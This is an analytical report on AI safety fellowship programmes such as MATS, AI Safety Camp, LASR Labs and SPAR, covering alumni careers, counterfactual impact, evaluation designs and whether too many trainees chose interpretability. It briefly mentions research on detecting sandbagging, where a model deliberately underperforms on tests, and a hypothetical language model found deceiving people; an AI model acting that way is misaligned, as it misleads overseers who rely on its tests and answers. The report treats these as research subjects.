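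Both projects show that a part-time team can produce substantial research if its members keep working on it. They also show why it is hard to credit a paper to any one programme. Michael Pearce, from the bilinear project, and Can Rager, from the maze project, both became MATS fellows, so a count of papers by MATS fellows could easily include work that began at the camp.

### How the results compare with full-time programmes

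The most careful evaluation of a part-time programme is Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (January 2024). Arb looked up 101 participants from three online camps. Not counting camp projects and follow-up work, 21 had published something on AI or AI safety since the camp but nothing before it. After excluding those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, Arb was left with eight who had plausibly changed careers because of the camp.

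On this basis, Arb estimated that 5–10% of participants became safety researchers who would not otherwise have done so, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 each. The cost was $6,000 under its most optimistic assumptions and $60,000 under its most pessimistic. The 5–10% figure could still be too high, because people who join a safety camp are already interested in the subject and some would have found another way into the field. The estimate also doesn't account for the quality of the researchers' work.

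The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment. Holton and Yagudin wrote it and disclosed that Arb's directors were camp alumni. It presents one of those directors, Gavin Leech, as a typical researcher from the camp. But its method of looking people up is better than relying on whoever answers a survey. Only 24 people, about a tenth of all participants, answered Arb's survey, and four of them called the camp pivotal.

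Few of the figures can be compared directly with those for MATS. Arb found that 67 of the 101 people (66%) had written something about AI, but this included forum posts and work unrelated to safety. In MATS's alumni survey, 68% of respondents had published alignment research, but fewer than half of alumni responded.

LASR Labs reports that four of its five teams in 2023 had papers accepted at workshops or conferences, and that all five teams from summer 2024 had papers accepted at NeurIPS workshops. An estimated quarter to a third of scholars in MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort had a peer-reviewed paper by the end of 2024. LASR participants were probably more likely to have a paper accepted, because the programme is built around writing one. However, three or four people shared each LASR paper, and most of the acceptances were at workshops.

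LASR is also far more expensive per project. Stipends for a team of three or four cost £33,000 to £44,000, before food, travel and office space. AI Safety Camp's organisers calculated that about $61,000 would pay for two of them to run 25 projects in 2026, or around $2,400 per project without stipends. A camp project could be much less likely to lead to a good paper and still be worth the money, particularly if it helps someone find out whether research suits them.

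### How the programmes have changed

SPAR has grown the most. It had 46 projects in spring 2025, more than 80 that autumn and over 130 in spring 2026, when it added biosecurity. Interpretability is now one of many subjects, including policy, security and the economic effects of AI. Projects end with an online Demo Day, where participants present to organisations including MATS.

AI Safety Camp has broadened too. Its eleventh edition, from January to April 2026, had 27 projects and an expected workload of ten hours a week, according to Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (AISC11)*, a listing of safety events. The projects ranged from mechanistic interpretability to campaigns for a pause in AI development, and AI Safety Camp (2025) also advertised a project to create a YouTube channel. The organisers still have to raise money for each edition, so they can't promise stipends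 when people apply.

LASR Labs has kept its format and its £11,000 stipend. It now aims for research on specific ways that advanced AI could cause harm, and more selective venues have accepted its papers. In an advertisement for the summer 2026 programme, Nawab (2026) reported that NeurIPS had accepted half of the spring 2025 cohort's papers. The next LASR Labs round begins in London on 11 January 2027.

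## Where did the scholars go afterwards?

Most former MATS scholars whose careers are known work in AI safety. The most detailed figures come from MATS's 2024 survey of its first four cohorts. Of the 72 alumni who answered, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on AI control, which tries to stop a system doing harm even if it is misaligned. This group included people on safety teams at AI companies. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, which often means living on short-term grants.

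Fewer than half of the alumni replied to MATS. Of those who replied, 78% were in safety work, but they make up only 36% of everyone MATS contacted. The true share for those cohorts could therefore be well below 78%, although some of the people who didn't reply must work in safety too.

MATS also reported that one respondent (1.4%) worked on capabilities, which means making AI more powerful. It had first published a figure of five people (7%), but explained in a correction that two of them had not finished the programme in time to belong in the survey. Two more had answered only in September 2024, too late for the statistics. Including those two would make it three out of 74 (4.1%), but MATS thought this would be misleading because other alumni had also answered late. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The third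 was working on start-ups meant to improve AI safety, so the category was loose.

Other estimates are higher. A MATS staff member has cited longer-term career data showing eight alumni in safety roles for every one in capabilities. If three quarters or more work in safety, then by that ratio about one in ten work in capabilities.

### Later totals

By August 2026, MATS had supported over 630 researchers, who had co-authored more than 215 papers. Its totals depend on whom it counts. The previous winter, it reported 446 fellows in one announcement and over 500 in another for the same application round.

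MATS said in its call for the summer 2026 cohort that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. The newest figure on its website is 75% of alumni from before 2026. This group includes people who finished in 2025, who have had less time to find a post, so the lower figure does not show that earlier alumni have been leaving.

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* provides a partial outside check. Clay reviewed the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS, and found that about 80% were still in AI safety. But Clay worked quickly, without a formal definition of safety work, and called the result directional. People who have left the field may also be less likely to list a safety fellowship on their profile.

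Clay estimated that 4.5% of alumni from all nine fellowships worked outside the safety teams at frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most advanced models. Several of the fellowships train people for policy or journalism, so the share among MATS alumni could be higher.

Clay found that 7% of MATS alumni did another fellowship afterwards, compared with 20% of alumni of the ERA fellowship in Cambridge. Among MATS alumni, 15% had done another fellowship before MATS.

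MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 and got 123 responses. It warned that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, and advised reading the results as an upper bound on its impact.

### What became of the interpretability scholars

None of these surveys separates interpretability from other subjects. The nearest thing to a count comes from Nanda, who wrote in August 2025 that seven of his former scholars were doing interpretability research at frontier laboratories. Two others led research teams at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. These nine were about 18% of the roughly 50 people he had mentored by then.

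Nanda was advertising for applicants and gave no figures for the other 41. Some of them were probably still studying, since about half of his recent scholars had been undergraduates, doctoral students or new PhD graduates when they joined. The 18% is therefore a poor guide to how many will eventually get such jobs or how many left the field.

He named only one of the nine, Arthur Conmy, who was then leading an applied interpretability team under him at Google DeepMind. Conmy's website shows that he worked at Redwood Research before MATS and joined Google DeepMind in 2023. There he was one of the main engineers who first added probes to Gemini, Google's AI model, according to an older MATS profile. By June 2026, Conmy described his job as post-training (the later stage of training, which shapes how a model behaves) to align Gemini better, and wrote about his interpretability research in the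 past tense. His MATS mentor page for the winter 2027 cohort, *Arthur Conmy*, now lists him at Anthropic.

The two team leaders appear to be Joseph Bloom and Alan Cooney. Bloom, who wrote SAELens, is Head of Model Transparency at the institute, according to MATS's *Joseph Bloom*. His team works on interpretability and on whether people can monitor what models are doing, and it has published research on detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Cooney was previously an investment consultant and start-up founder. According to MATS's *Alan Cooney*, he leads a team that assesses the capabilities and risks of new models, but that profile uses the institute's former name, so it may be out of date.

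The table lists nine former scholars profiled on MATS's website, including its homepage, *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*. The first seven either had Nanda as a mentor or did interpretability research, and the last two come from other streams for comparison. MATS chooses whom to feature and has good reason to pick people with impressive jobs, so the table shows where scholars can end up but not where most did.

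| Former scholar | Mentor at MATS | Career since | Latest listed subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur Conmy | Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind, then Anthropic | Using interpretability on safety problems |
| Joseph Bloom | Neel Nanda | Co-founded Decode Research, then joined the UK AI Security Institute | Interpretability and monitoring |
| Alan Cooney | Neel Nanda | UK AI Security Institute | Capabilities and risks of new models |
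| Cody Rushing | Neel Nanda | Redwood Research | AI control |
| Nina Panickssery | Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | Alignment of language models |
| Jesse Hoogland | Evan Hubinger | Executive director of Timaeus | Developmental interpretability |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Evan Hubinger | Chief executive of Apollo Research | Technical alignment |
| Dan Valentine | Ethan Perez | Anthropic | Supervising models on tasks that are hard to check |
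| Thomas Larsen | John Wentworth, then Nate Soares | Founded the Center for AI Policy, then joined the AI Futures Project | AI forecasting |

Interpretability is still a main subject for only three of the first seven scholars. Rushing, who helped explain copy suppression, now works on control, and Cooney's team evaluates models. For these two, an interpretability stream was a way into AI safety in general. Counting everyone who trained in interpretability would therefore overstate how many researchers the programmes added to the field.

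Several of these people have become mentors. Panickssery has supervised participants at SPAR and MATS, and Hobbhahn has mentored at MATS. Conmy plans to interview people from Nanda's research sprint whom Nanda doesn't have room for, so a trainee who misses a place in Nanda's stream may get one with a former scholar.

### The organisations they founded

MATS said in January 2026 that around 10% of its alumni had co-founded AI safety organisations or research teams, more than 30 in all. Founders differ in how much credit they give the programme.

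Hobbhahn makes the strongest claim, that Apollo Research, the London organisation he co-founded, "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He says founders need to know and trust one another, and at MATS they could meet people with similar interests and see how their research progressed without committing to anything. Lee Sharkey, another co-founder, was a mentor in the same winter 2022–23 cohort.

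The founders of Timaeus were more cautious in the 2024 survey. One wrote that something like Timaeus's research agenda would probably have existed anyway, but that they had probably brought it forward by more than a year. Hoogland had joined Hubinger's stream to study deceptive AI, and became interested there in how systems develop during training. He then helped organise two conferences, which led to Timaeus's agenda.

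The survey also includes two less well-known organisations. A founder of Cadenza Labs thought it probably would not have existed in any form without MATS. A founder of PRISM Eval said the programme had saved more than six months and greatly improved the result. Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, who co-founded PRISM Eval, has since left to start another company.

Decode Research, which develops Neuronpedia, came out of the spring 2024 extension. MATS called it the only clear case in that group of a scholar carrying out a plan to start an organisation. In his published testimonial, Bloom recommends MATS as a way to learn quickly and build a network but doesn't mention Decode Research. MATS has also listed Decode Research among the following cohort's achievements, so anyone adding up the cohorts' results could count it twice.

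MATS also lists Leap Labs among its alumni's start-ups, but neither the published survey responses nor the homepage includes the founders' account of what they owe to the programme. The founders MATS does quote are those whose organisations survived long enough to be quoted. People whose plans failed might also have credited MATS with helping them start, but nobody has published how many there were.

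### Doctorates, short grants and unemployment

Many scholars went back to a university or continued their research alone. In the 2024 survey, one had begun graduate study at Oxford and was continuing their MATS research. Another had returned to a PhD at Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from the programme into a doctoral project. A third was a postdoctoral researcher in an unrelated subject who thought about alignment in their spare time.

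Results were worse in the months just after the programme. MATS followed up 18 of the 36 scholars from the spring 2024 extension about five months after it ended. Six were doing independent research and four were studying for PhDs. Three had no job, grant or university place. MATS called this a partial failure to prepare scholars for leaving, and planned more career coaching and better backup plans.

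Most scholars in the extension had hoped to join a frontier laboratory, but MATS found no clear case of any of them doing so. One person did join a laboratory, in a technical role outside safety. Nanda's seven successes look much better, but his scholars had passed a harder selection process. Some had also finished more than two years before he counted them, whereas people at a five-month follow-up are still applying.

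At the end of the extension, 16 scholars answered a survey. At least 60% of them worried about having enough technical experience, because leading laboratories often asked for three to five years of software or machine-learning engineering. Some had visa problems or could not find a research community near home. A few wondered whether another round of MATS was their best realistic option.

Independent research can also wear people down. One respondent to the 2024 survey had been applying for safety posts for years and was starting to doubt that they would make a difference. They had found living on short-term grants too stressful. Another planned to finish a current project and then decide whether to leave technical research for work like grant-making or helping to run a programme such as MATS.

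MATS asked the same alumni whether it had made any of their outcomes worse. Many said no, but several described real costs:

- One said the experience was slightly negative overall. It had made them feel they had no place in the AI safety community and had slowed their involvement, though they did not put all the blame on MATS.
- A former machine-learning engineer thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their job, where the technical problems were harder.
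- A doctoral student's relationship with their supervisor had suffered slightly, because they had left for a while to do unrelated work.
- Someone who had since taken the ARENA course would have preferred to attend MATS a year later, with better programming skills.

We can't tell from these answers how common such experiences were. Alumni who felt out of place may well have been less willing to fill in a survey for the programme, so they could be more common among those who never replied. Feeling unsuited to the field is not always a bad result, and the first of these respondents wondered whether the realisation had been for the better.

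### Should scholars go to frontier laboratories?

Before its winter 2023–24 career fair, MATS asked scholars which organisations they would most like to see there. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI came top, though the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that only 23 scholars answered. Wanting to see a company at a fair is also a weaker sign of interest than applying for a job there. The result still led readers to argue about where scholars ought to go.

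Akash, a commenter who worked on AI policy, suspected that most scholars could do more good outside the frontier laboratories. He suggested the British and American government institutes, METR (a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do) or new organisations. The laboratories were already popular and could pay well, so he thought one more able applicant would make less difference there than in government. He also argued that MATS could not treat scholars' preferences as a given, because it chose both the mentors and the scholars. If it picked mentors whose research centred on company teams, it would attract people who wanted to join those teams.

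Nanda, who noted his bias as a Google DeepMind employee, thought the preferences were reasonable as long as scholars meant the safety teams. He thought it extremely important that whoever builds very advanced AI has an excellent alignment team. Some research requires direct access to the newest models, and he expected a junior researcher to learn more engineering at a large laboratory. He was also sceptical about inexperienced people founding organisations, which is very hard to do well.

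Nanda's argument was strongest for interpretability. The government institutes and METR mostly did evaluations, while far more of that winter's scholars had worked on interpretability. For them, he thought Anthropic was clearly a fantastic option and DeepMind and OpenAI were decent ones. The main alternatives he could name were Apollo Research and various academic groups.

MATS partly agreed with Akash and said it had been trying to find more governance mentors. In summer 2023 it had approached seven, and only one was interested. It also doubted that scholars could easily start organisations instead, because many alumni who had tried were struggling to raise money. Akash thought $300,000 was a reasonable sum to raise and would support a team of three for about nine months. MATS thought that was a little low and asked why he believed it would be easy to get.

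Another reader worried that scholars wanted these jobs for the prestige. MATS replied that mentors had rated the median scholar 8 out of 10 for commitment to reducing AI risk, and that 85% scored at least 6. This did not reassure the reader, because many of the mentors worked at frontier laboratories. MATS then reported that 63% of the scholars who scored 5 or lower had a mentor at a laboratory, compared with 27% of those who scored higher. It suggested that laboratory mentors might be stricter judges or might have more scholars with weak commitment, and thought both were probably true. The reader found the second explanation much more likely. The ratings cannot distinguish between these explanations, because different mentors rated different scholars.

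Some later developments support Akash's view. The UK AI Security Institute now has a team working partly on interpretability, led by one of Nanda's former scholars, and Goodfire, an interpretability company, is on MATS's list of employers. Scholars who want to continue in the subject have more places to go than in early 2024. But Nanda was right that some projects need a laboratory's cooperation. For example, only Google could have deployed Conmy's probes for Gemini.

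Conmy's later job also shows how hard it is to classify laboratory staff as working on safety or capabilities. Post-training that makes Gemini follow people's intentions more reliably is alignment work, but it also improves Google's product.

Frontier laboratories remain a common goal and are still hard to enter. When MATS launched its residency in August 2026, its list of intended applicants included alumni who were "temporarily unable to join a frontier lab".

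## How much of this would have happened without the programmes?

A programme's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose two scholars finish the same stream and both get jobs in interpretability. Without the programme, the first, who had already been writing to researchers, would have found a mentor within a few months, while the second would have stayed in a software job. Both count as successes in the placement rate, but the programme only helped the first scholar start sooner, whereas it changed the second's career.

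Arthur Conmy was already a published interpretability researcher when he joined Nanda's MATS stream, while Alan Cooney came from outside the field. MATS seems more likely to have changed Cooney's career than Conmy's, but nobody can observe what either would have done without it.

MATS scholars can go on to good careers for four reasons. They learn to do research. Their paper and their place on a selective programme are credentials that make them easier to hire. They meet collaborators and future employers. And MATS picks people who were likely to do well anyway, so it would have impressive alumni even if it taught them nothing. Training adds to what the field can do, but a credential may only affect which of two equally good applicants gets a post.

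### What scholars expected to do otherwise

At the start of the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked scholars what they would most likely be doing that winter if it did not exist. The most common answer, at 24%, was independent alignment research without a mentor. Of the scholars, 21% expected to work at a technology company outside alignment, 13% to do alignment research with a mentor, and 13% to take classes. MATS does not make clear whether scholars could give more than one answer, so the share who expected to do alignment research anyway was between 24% and 37%.

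Eight scholars expected to have a mentor even without MATS, and seven of them were students. One scholar would instead have joined the Astra Fellowship, a programme that another Berkeley organisation was running at the same time.

Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, similarly suggests that without such programmes, junior researchers would apply for funding, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails. If that is right, MATS mostly improved the supervision of people who were already trying to enter the field. MATS is more likely to have changed the careers of the 21% with ordinary technology jobs, but the question covered only one winter, and some of them might have moved into safety work by the summer anyway.

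In *Do AI Safety Talent Programmes Work?* (2026), the evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters cited MATS's 2024 alumni survey, in which 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters argued that people this motivated were the most likely to have found their way into alignment research anyway, so the results MATS reports as its achievements might instead reflect whom it selected.

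Some MATS alumni would have accepted little money to take part, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that they would have done the research without the programme. When MATS asked some of them why, their reasons included savings and jobs to return to, but also the housing, food and office space that MATS provided. Someone who would do MATS for free might not spend three months researching alone while paying their own rent.

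### How to read "possibly" and "probably"

MATS's best-known evidence of its effect comes from its 2024 survey, in which 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Only 68% of the 72 respondents had published alignment research, so the 78% presumably refers to those 49 or so people. If so, about 38 people gave one of the two answers, roughly a quarter of all the alumni MATS had contacted.

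MATS did not report the "possibly" and "probably" answers separately, although they mean very different things. If "possibly" means a 20% chance that the paper needed MATS and "probably" means a 70% chance, MATS would have been necessary for between about 16% of the publications, if everyone in the 78% chose "possibly", and about 55%, if everyone chose "probably".

Some respondents also seem to have found the options hard to apply. One alumnus, asked how MATS had influenced the two conferences they had organised, selected "Probably no version of this would have happened otherwise", a speed-up of less than six months and a speed-up of more than six months. MATS may have influenced the two conferences differently, but such an answer is hard to turn into a number.

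Even a confident "probably" applies only to one particular paper. A scholar can truthfully say that a paper would not exist without the programme, even if they would have written a different one at a university. Somebody else might also have produced the same result. Anthropic published the same basic sparse autoencoder method only weeks after the group that included a MATS scholar.

Alumni reported more modest effects on timing. MATS reported that 10% of alumni thought the programme had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. Only 8% said it had made the publication's quality "much higher".

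### What the missing answers could change

The 2024 figures also depend on who replied. MATS heard from 46% of the alumni it contacted, and 78% of those were working on alignment. If p is the share of the other 54% who were doing so, the true share is

0.46 × 0.78 + 0.54 × p.

| Share of non-respondents working on alignment | Share of all alumni |
|---|---|
| 0% | 36% |
| 25% | 49% |
| 50% | 63% |
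| 78% | 78% |
| 100% | 90% |

Public career records can narrow the range left by the survey, because they can show where people work even if those people did not reply. MATS's four early cohorts would match the roughly 80% in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* only if about 82% of the people who did not reply were in the field. The two counts cover different cohorts and define the work differently, but they suggest that the true share is much closer to 78% than to 36%. MATS said in a comment on the survey that it was using public career records to trace every alumnus.

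Nobody can look up whether a programme caused a career, so the evidence depends entirely on the people who answer surveys, and it is weakest when few do. For example, four people called AI Safety Camp pivotal, which was 16.7% of those who answered its survey. Arb Research calculated that the share among all participants would be 1.6% if the camp had been pivotal for none of the 225 who didn't answer, and 92% if it had been pivotal for all of them.

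Even if every alumnus had answered the survey, the results would not show how many would have worked on alignment without the programme. If 78% of alumni work on alignment and 60% would have done so anyway, the programme raised the share by 18 percentage points. If only 20% would have done so anyway, it raised the share by 58 points.

### What alumni credit for their progress

When MATS asked alumni in 2024 how the programme had helped them with job applications, 49% said it had improved their research or technical skills, 38% said it had given them career capital that employers could recognise, and 8% said it had not contributed. In response to a separate question, 63% said they had met a research collaborator through MATS, while 15% said they had made none of the listed types of connection.

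An online analysis of MATS's selection process, generated on 10 May 2026, reports what alumni credited in the 2025 survey. It has no named author, but it almost certainly comes from someone working with or for MATS, because it uses MATS's application records, mentor ratings and reviews with names removed. An AI assistant seems to have done part of the work, since the analysis includes a note that a data problem was "saved to project memory". The analysis is best read as an internal working document, with its conclusions checked against its tables.

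| What respondents credited, 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from their mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

According to the written conclusions, connections and a stronger CV "dominate the list" and alumni named skills less often, but skills come first in the table. Adding CVs, connections and references together would put them ahead of skills, but people could presumably choose several of these, so the total would count some people more than once. Only two people separate skills from CVs, so the data do not show which mattered more.

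Another table in the same analysis looks wrong. It puts all 18 respondents from one cohort at frontier laboratories, and at least half of those from every other cohort. When MATS followed up its spring 2024 extension, it found that one of 18 people worked at a frontier laboratory. The analysis probably put employers in the wrong categories. It also splits the respondents into groups of 4 to 20, so even correct percentages would be weak evidence of differences between cohorts.

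Both surveys suggest that alumni see skills and credentials as similarly important. But alumni cannot easily judge how much they would have learned elsewhere. In summer 2023, MATS asked scholars to rate how much their technical skills had grown compared with what they would otherwise have done that summer. The average was 7.2 out of 10, according to the *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*. This is a better question than a before-and-after rating, but scholars still had to guess how much they would have learned otherwise.

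### Comparing people just above and just below the line

A stronger test would compare scholars with similar applicants who were rejected. Thomas-Walters proposed a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants just above and just below the selection cut-off. The two groups should be nearly as good as each other. If those above the cut-off do much better afterwards, and there is no such jump elsewhere in the rankings, the programme is the likely reason. Other researchers have used this design to study early-career research grants.

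Programmes could do this with old records. They already have applicants' scores, and employment and publications are mostly public. Thomas-Walters suggested checking who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. Past applicants gave their details to apply, so programmes would first need their consent or another documented legal basis for the research.

Nanda's research sprint provides an unusually good cut-off for estimating a programme's effect. Everyone who reaches it has done the same training, Nanda judges them on similar work, and he considers his assessments very noisy. Comparing the few lowest-ranked people he accepted with the few highest-ranked he turned away would give an estimate of what the main phase added. Because both groups had the training, estimating its effect would require comparing the weakest applicants he admitted to it with the strongest he rejected.

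The difficulty is that few people in each round are close to the line. Suppose 80% of the people just above it were in safety work 18 months later, compared with 60% of those just below. A study would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, by the standard formula for comparing two percentages. At four people from each side of Nanda's cut per round, reaching that number would take 20 rounds, or ten years at two rounds a year.

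Near misses also find help elsewhere. Some of the people Nanda turns away get another MATS mentor or write a paper with his help, and many people apply to several fellowships. The applicant in *My MATS 11.0 application experience* got into MATS after rejections from Astra and OpenAI's safety fellowship, so they could have been in the comparison group in a study of Astra. If half the near misses joined a programme that helped them equally, the 20-point difference above would shrink to 10, and the study would need about 290 people in each group. It would also measure the benefit of one programme over the next best option, which is useful to a funder choosing between them but less useful for judging fellowships as a whole.

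Pooling several programmes, as Thomas-Walters recommends, would give a larger sample. So would using MATS's waiting list, which had about 63 people on it in summer 2026. Those who never got a place could be compared with the lowest-ranked people who did, and an 18-month check would be possible from late 2027. MATS's central score has a clear cut-off but is less suitable, because MATS found that mentors almost never ranked applicants who had only just passed it. People just above and just below the cut-off therefore had nearly the same chance of a place.

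Several readers objected that this design studies the wrong people. One, who had worked on selection for the training programme ML4Good, said its courses were mostly for the best three participants, who often had more impact than the other twelve combined. A comparison of applicants near the cut-off would leave out the strongest ones. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants were also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points seem right. A funder could use this design to judge whether ten more places would be worth paying for, but not whether MATS made a difference to someone like Conmy.

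The measured effect also depends on when a study checks whether scholars work in safety. Kidd said in the same discussion that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible. If a scholar starts safety work in 2024 instead of 2026, a check in 2025 will show a large effect and a check in 2027 will show none, even though the scholar gained two years of work. A study should therefore record when people started as well as whether they did.

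### Following everyone, or drawing lots

A simpler option is for a programme to follow all its rejected applicants. This group would be much larger, but the comparison would tend to overstate the programme's effect because the people it admitted were probably better to begin with. A small difference would therefore be more informative than a large one. One reader suggested paying rejected applicants $50 each to answer a survey, but tracing their careers through public information would avoid another non-response problem.

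Another worry was that a programme could run the comparison privately and publish it only if the result was good. Registering the analysis in advance would make this harder. It would also help if the people classifying careers did not know who had been admitted.

Drawing lots would remove most of the selection problem. A mentor with eight places might name twelve acceptable applicants, take the top four and draw lots among the other eight for the remaining four places. On average, winners and losers would differ only by chance before the programme. The result would apply only to applicants near the cutoff, and losers could still go elsewhere.

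Kidd opposed randomising admissions. He thought very capable AI might be only a few years away, so a slightly weaker cohort could be a serious loss, and the most important results would take 6 to 18 months to appear. Mentors also volunteer their time, and the best ones want to choose whom they work with. These are good reasons not to randomise a whole cohort, but they are much weaker objections to a lottery among applicants a mentor has already accepted and can barely tell apart. They do not apply to a study of past applicants.

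Nobody seems to have published a study of an AI safety fellowship with a comparison group, follow-up of rejected applicants or randomisation. Thomas-Walters audited 17 programmes, including MATS, ARENA, LASR Labs, SPAR and AI Safety Camp, and found none. Only two of the programmes published a response rate alongside their survey results. ML4Good responded to the audit by publishing an impact assessment and said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

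Some relevant evidence may be unpublished. Kidd said that the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results, and that MATS was preparing its own updated analysis. Outsiders cannot tell whether the funder compared scholars with people outside the programme.

### Whose jobs and whose time?

A programme can change a scholar's career without adding a researcher to the field. This happens when the scholar takes a post that an equally good person would otherwise have filled. Suppose ten scholars find jobs, but four would have found similar ones anyway, and equally good candidates would have filled four of the other six posts. The programme then added two researchers to the field.

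Competition for posts raises a serious concern that people from the programmes fill jobs that similarly capable applicants would otherwise have taken. A reader of *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* argued that an employer with 300 to 500 applicants for a post may turn away many who are similarly capable, some of whom eventually leave for other fields. Hiring managers could help clarify how often this happens. Thomas-Walters suggested asking them, when they make an offer, who else was in the final group and what they would have done if the chosen candidate had not applied.

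The calculation is different for scholars who create jobs. If Marius Hobbhahn is right about how Apollo Research began, the jobs it filled would not have existed without MATS. Programmes may also save employers effort by identifying good candidates, even when they don't change how many people are employed.

Mentoring took 74% of mentors away from their own projects in winter 2023–24. Some said they would otherwise have mentored for another programme, so not all of the supervision was new.

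In his stream, Nanda spends roughly 60 hours in meetings over ten weeks, at six hours a week, not counting selection or messages. Eight scholars working full-time put in about 3,200 hours, or more than 50 for each hour of meetings. Whether this is a good use of Nanda's time depends on how much research he would have done in those 60 hours and how many of the 3,200 hours the scholars would have spent on research anyway.

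## Did the programmes train too many people in interpretability?

After its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS decided that mechanistic interpretability had been over-represented in its scholars' research. It planned to reduce the subject's share in the next cohort and give more places to evaluations, AI control and scalable oversight (the study of how to supervise AI systems on tasks that people find hard to check). Critics had complained since the previous summer that too many newcomers to AI safety were choosing interpretability, and some interpretability researchers came to agree.

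### How large the share was

| Cohort | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Final projects involving mechanistic interpretability | 20% |
| Winter 2023–24 | Talks featuring mechanistic interpretability | 37% |
| Winter 2023–24 | Talks featuring any interpretability | 52% |
| Winter 2023–24 | Scholars' research on interpretability | 44% |
| Summer 2024 | Planned share of scholars' research on interpretability | 35% |
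| Winter 2024–25 | Scholars with interpretability mentors | 23% |

Mechanistic interpretability's share nearly doubled between summer 2023 and the following winter, when at least four new interpretability mentors joined. The 52% and 44% figures describe the same cohort and probably differ because of how MATS counted. For example, a talk about using a model's activations to detect lying involves interpretability, but MATS could reasonably class the scholar's research as evaluations.

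For summer 2024, MATS planned to raise the share of oversight and control from 17% to 27%, while evaluations and demonstrations stayed almost level. A reader of the mentor list asked whether the cut to interpretability had started. One mentor estimated that 11 of the 39 mentors (28%) did mechanistic interpretability, compared with about 8 of 23 (35%) the previous winter. Nanda replied that the number of scholars mattered much more than the number of mentors, since he alone had taken ten scholars.

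The number of interpretability scholars at MATS may not have fallen at first. There were about 28 in winter 2023–24 (44% of 63 scholars), and the 35% planned for summer 2024 would have been about 31 of roughly 90. The number clearly fell in winter 2024–25, when 18 of 77 scholars had interpretability mentors, according to provisional figures. MATS made this reduction deliberately, turning away most of the interpretability researchers who applied to mentor.

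MATS has kept growing since then. The post *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* puts it at more than 200 people a year. If interpretability had kept its 23% share, about 46 of them would be new interpretability researchers, close to the roughly 50 from summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 combined.

### What beginners were choosing

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught AI safety courses at the French organisation EffiSciences, made a detailed case against this concentration in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). Segerie had steered students towards the subject and now thought this had been a mistake. The post gave four pieces of evidence that too many junior researchers were choosing it:

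- At ARENA in June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects were about interpretability.
- At the last three ML4Good bootcamps, all the students started out interested in it.
- Interpretability hackathons run by Apart Research, which organises weekend research competitions, drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other hackathons.
- Interpretability streams at MATS were among the hardest to get into, and people who tried hard and missed out became discouraged.

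The projects people chose in ARENA and the popularity of MATS streams are good evidence of what attracted beginners but weaker evidence of what they went on to do. An ARENA project lasts about a week, and a MATS stream trains only as many people as its mentor has places for, however many apply.

Callum McDougall, who had just run that ARENA course, objected that the projects were meant to teach engineering and teamwork, and that the organisers had not originally planned to push people towards safety topics. He thought participants had picked interpretability because they spent a lot of time around people who worked on it. By the end, participants' opinions of interpretability had shifted in both directions, while their views of technical safety research as a whole had improved more consistently. McDougall said he had chosen interpretability over a career in finance, not over other safety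 research.

If McDougall's case is typical, a popular subject can bring people into AI safety without taking them from neglected parts of it. He still accepted that the course might have focused too much on interpretability, and ARENA later devoted a smaller share of its teaching to it.

### Whether interpretability helps with safety

Segerie's main argument was that interpretability is a poor way to make AI safe, whoever works on it. Segerie went through Nanda's list of 20 ways the research might help and rejected most of them, usually because another method would do the job more directly. Segerie expected that if DeepMind announced it had found a language model deceiving people, the researchers would have discovered the deception mainly by talking to the model.

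Some researchers hoped to list every feature in a model and check for dangerous ones. Segerie thought this could not work, even if they found all the features. A feature that responds to guns might mean that the model is planning violence, or just that it can recognise a gun. Dangerous abilities such as hacking or manipulation also depend on many features working together, each of which may be harmless alone.

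Explaining whole computations looked no easier. In their indirect object study, Wang and colleagues had explained why GPT-2 Small prefers "Mary" to "John" in one kind of sentence, but not why the model considered those two names in the first place. Segerie recommended putting more effort into governance, tests for dangerous capabilities, and keeping AI systems' reasoning in readable English so that people could monitor it.

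Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked on alignment and AI governance, replied that this was the wrong way to judge basic science. Nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding what it was, and Ngo considered interpretability the best route to understanding how neural networks learn. He thought so many people worked on it mainly because they saw no equally promising alternatives. Segerie pointed to the alternatives in the post, but Ngo answered that the post had mostly asserted their value without arguing for it.

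Evan Hubinger made a similar point about deception. Segerie had quoted him on how hard deception would be to detect with interpretability tools, but Hubinger said he expected it to be even harder to detect with the other methods.

Segerie's case is incomplete, as Ngo and Hubinger show, because even if interpretability is unlikely to work, moving people out of it only helps if they can do something better. Ngo defended interpretability, but he also said that, judging by Segerie's counts, junior researchers were probably giving it too much weight.

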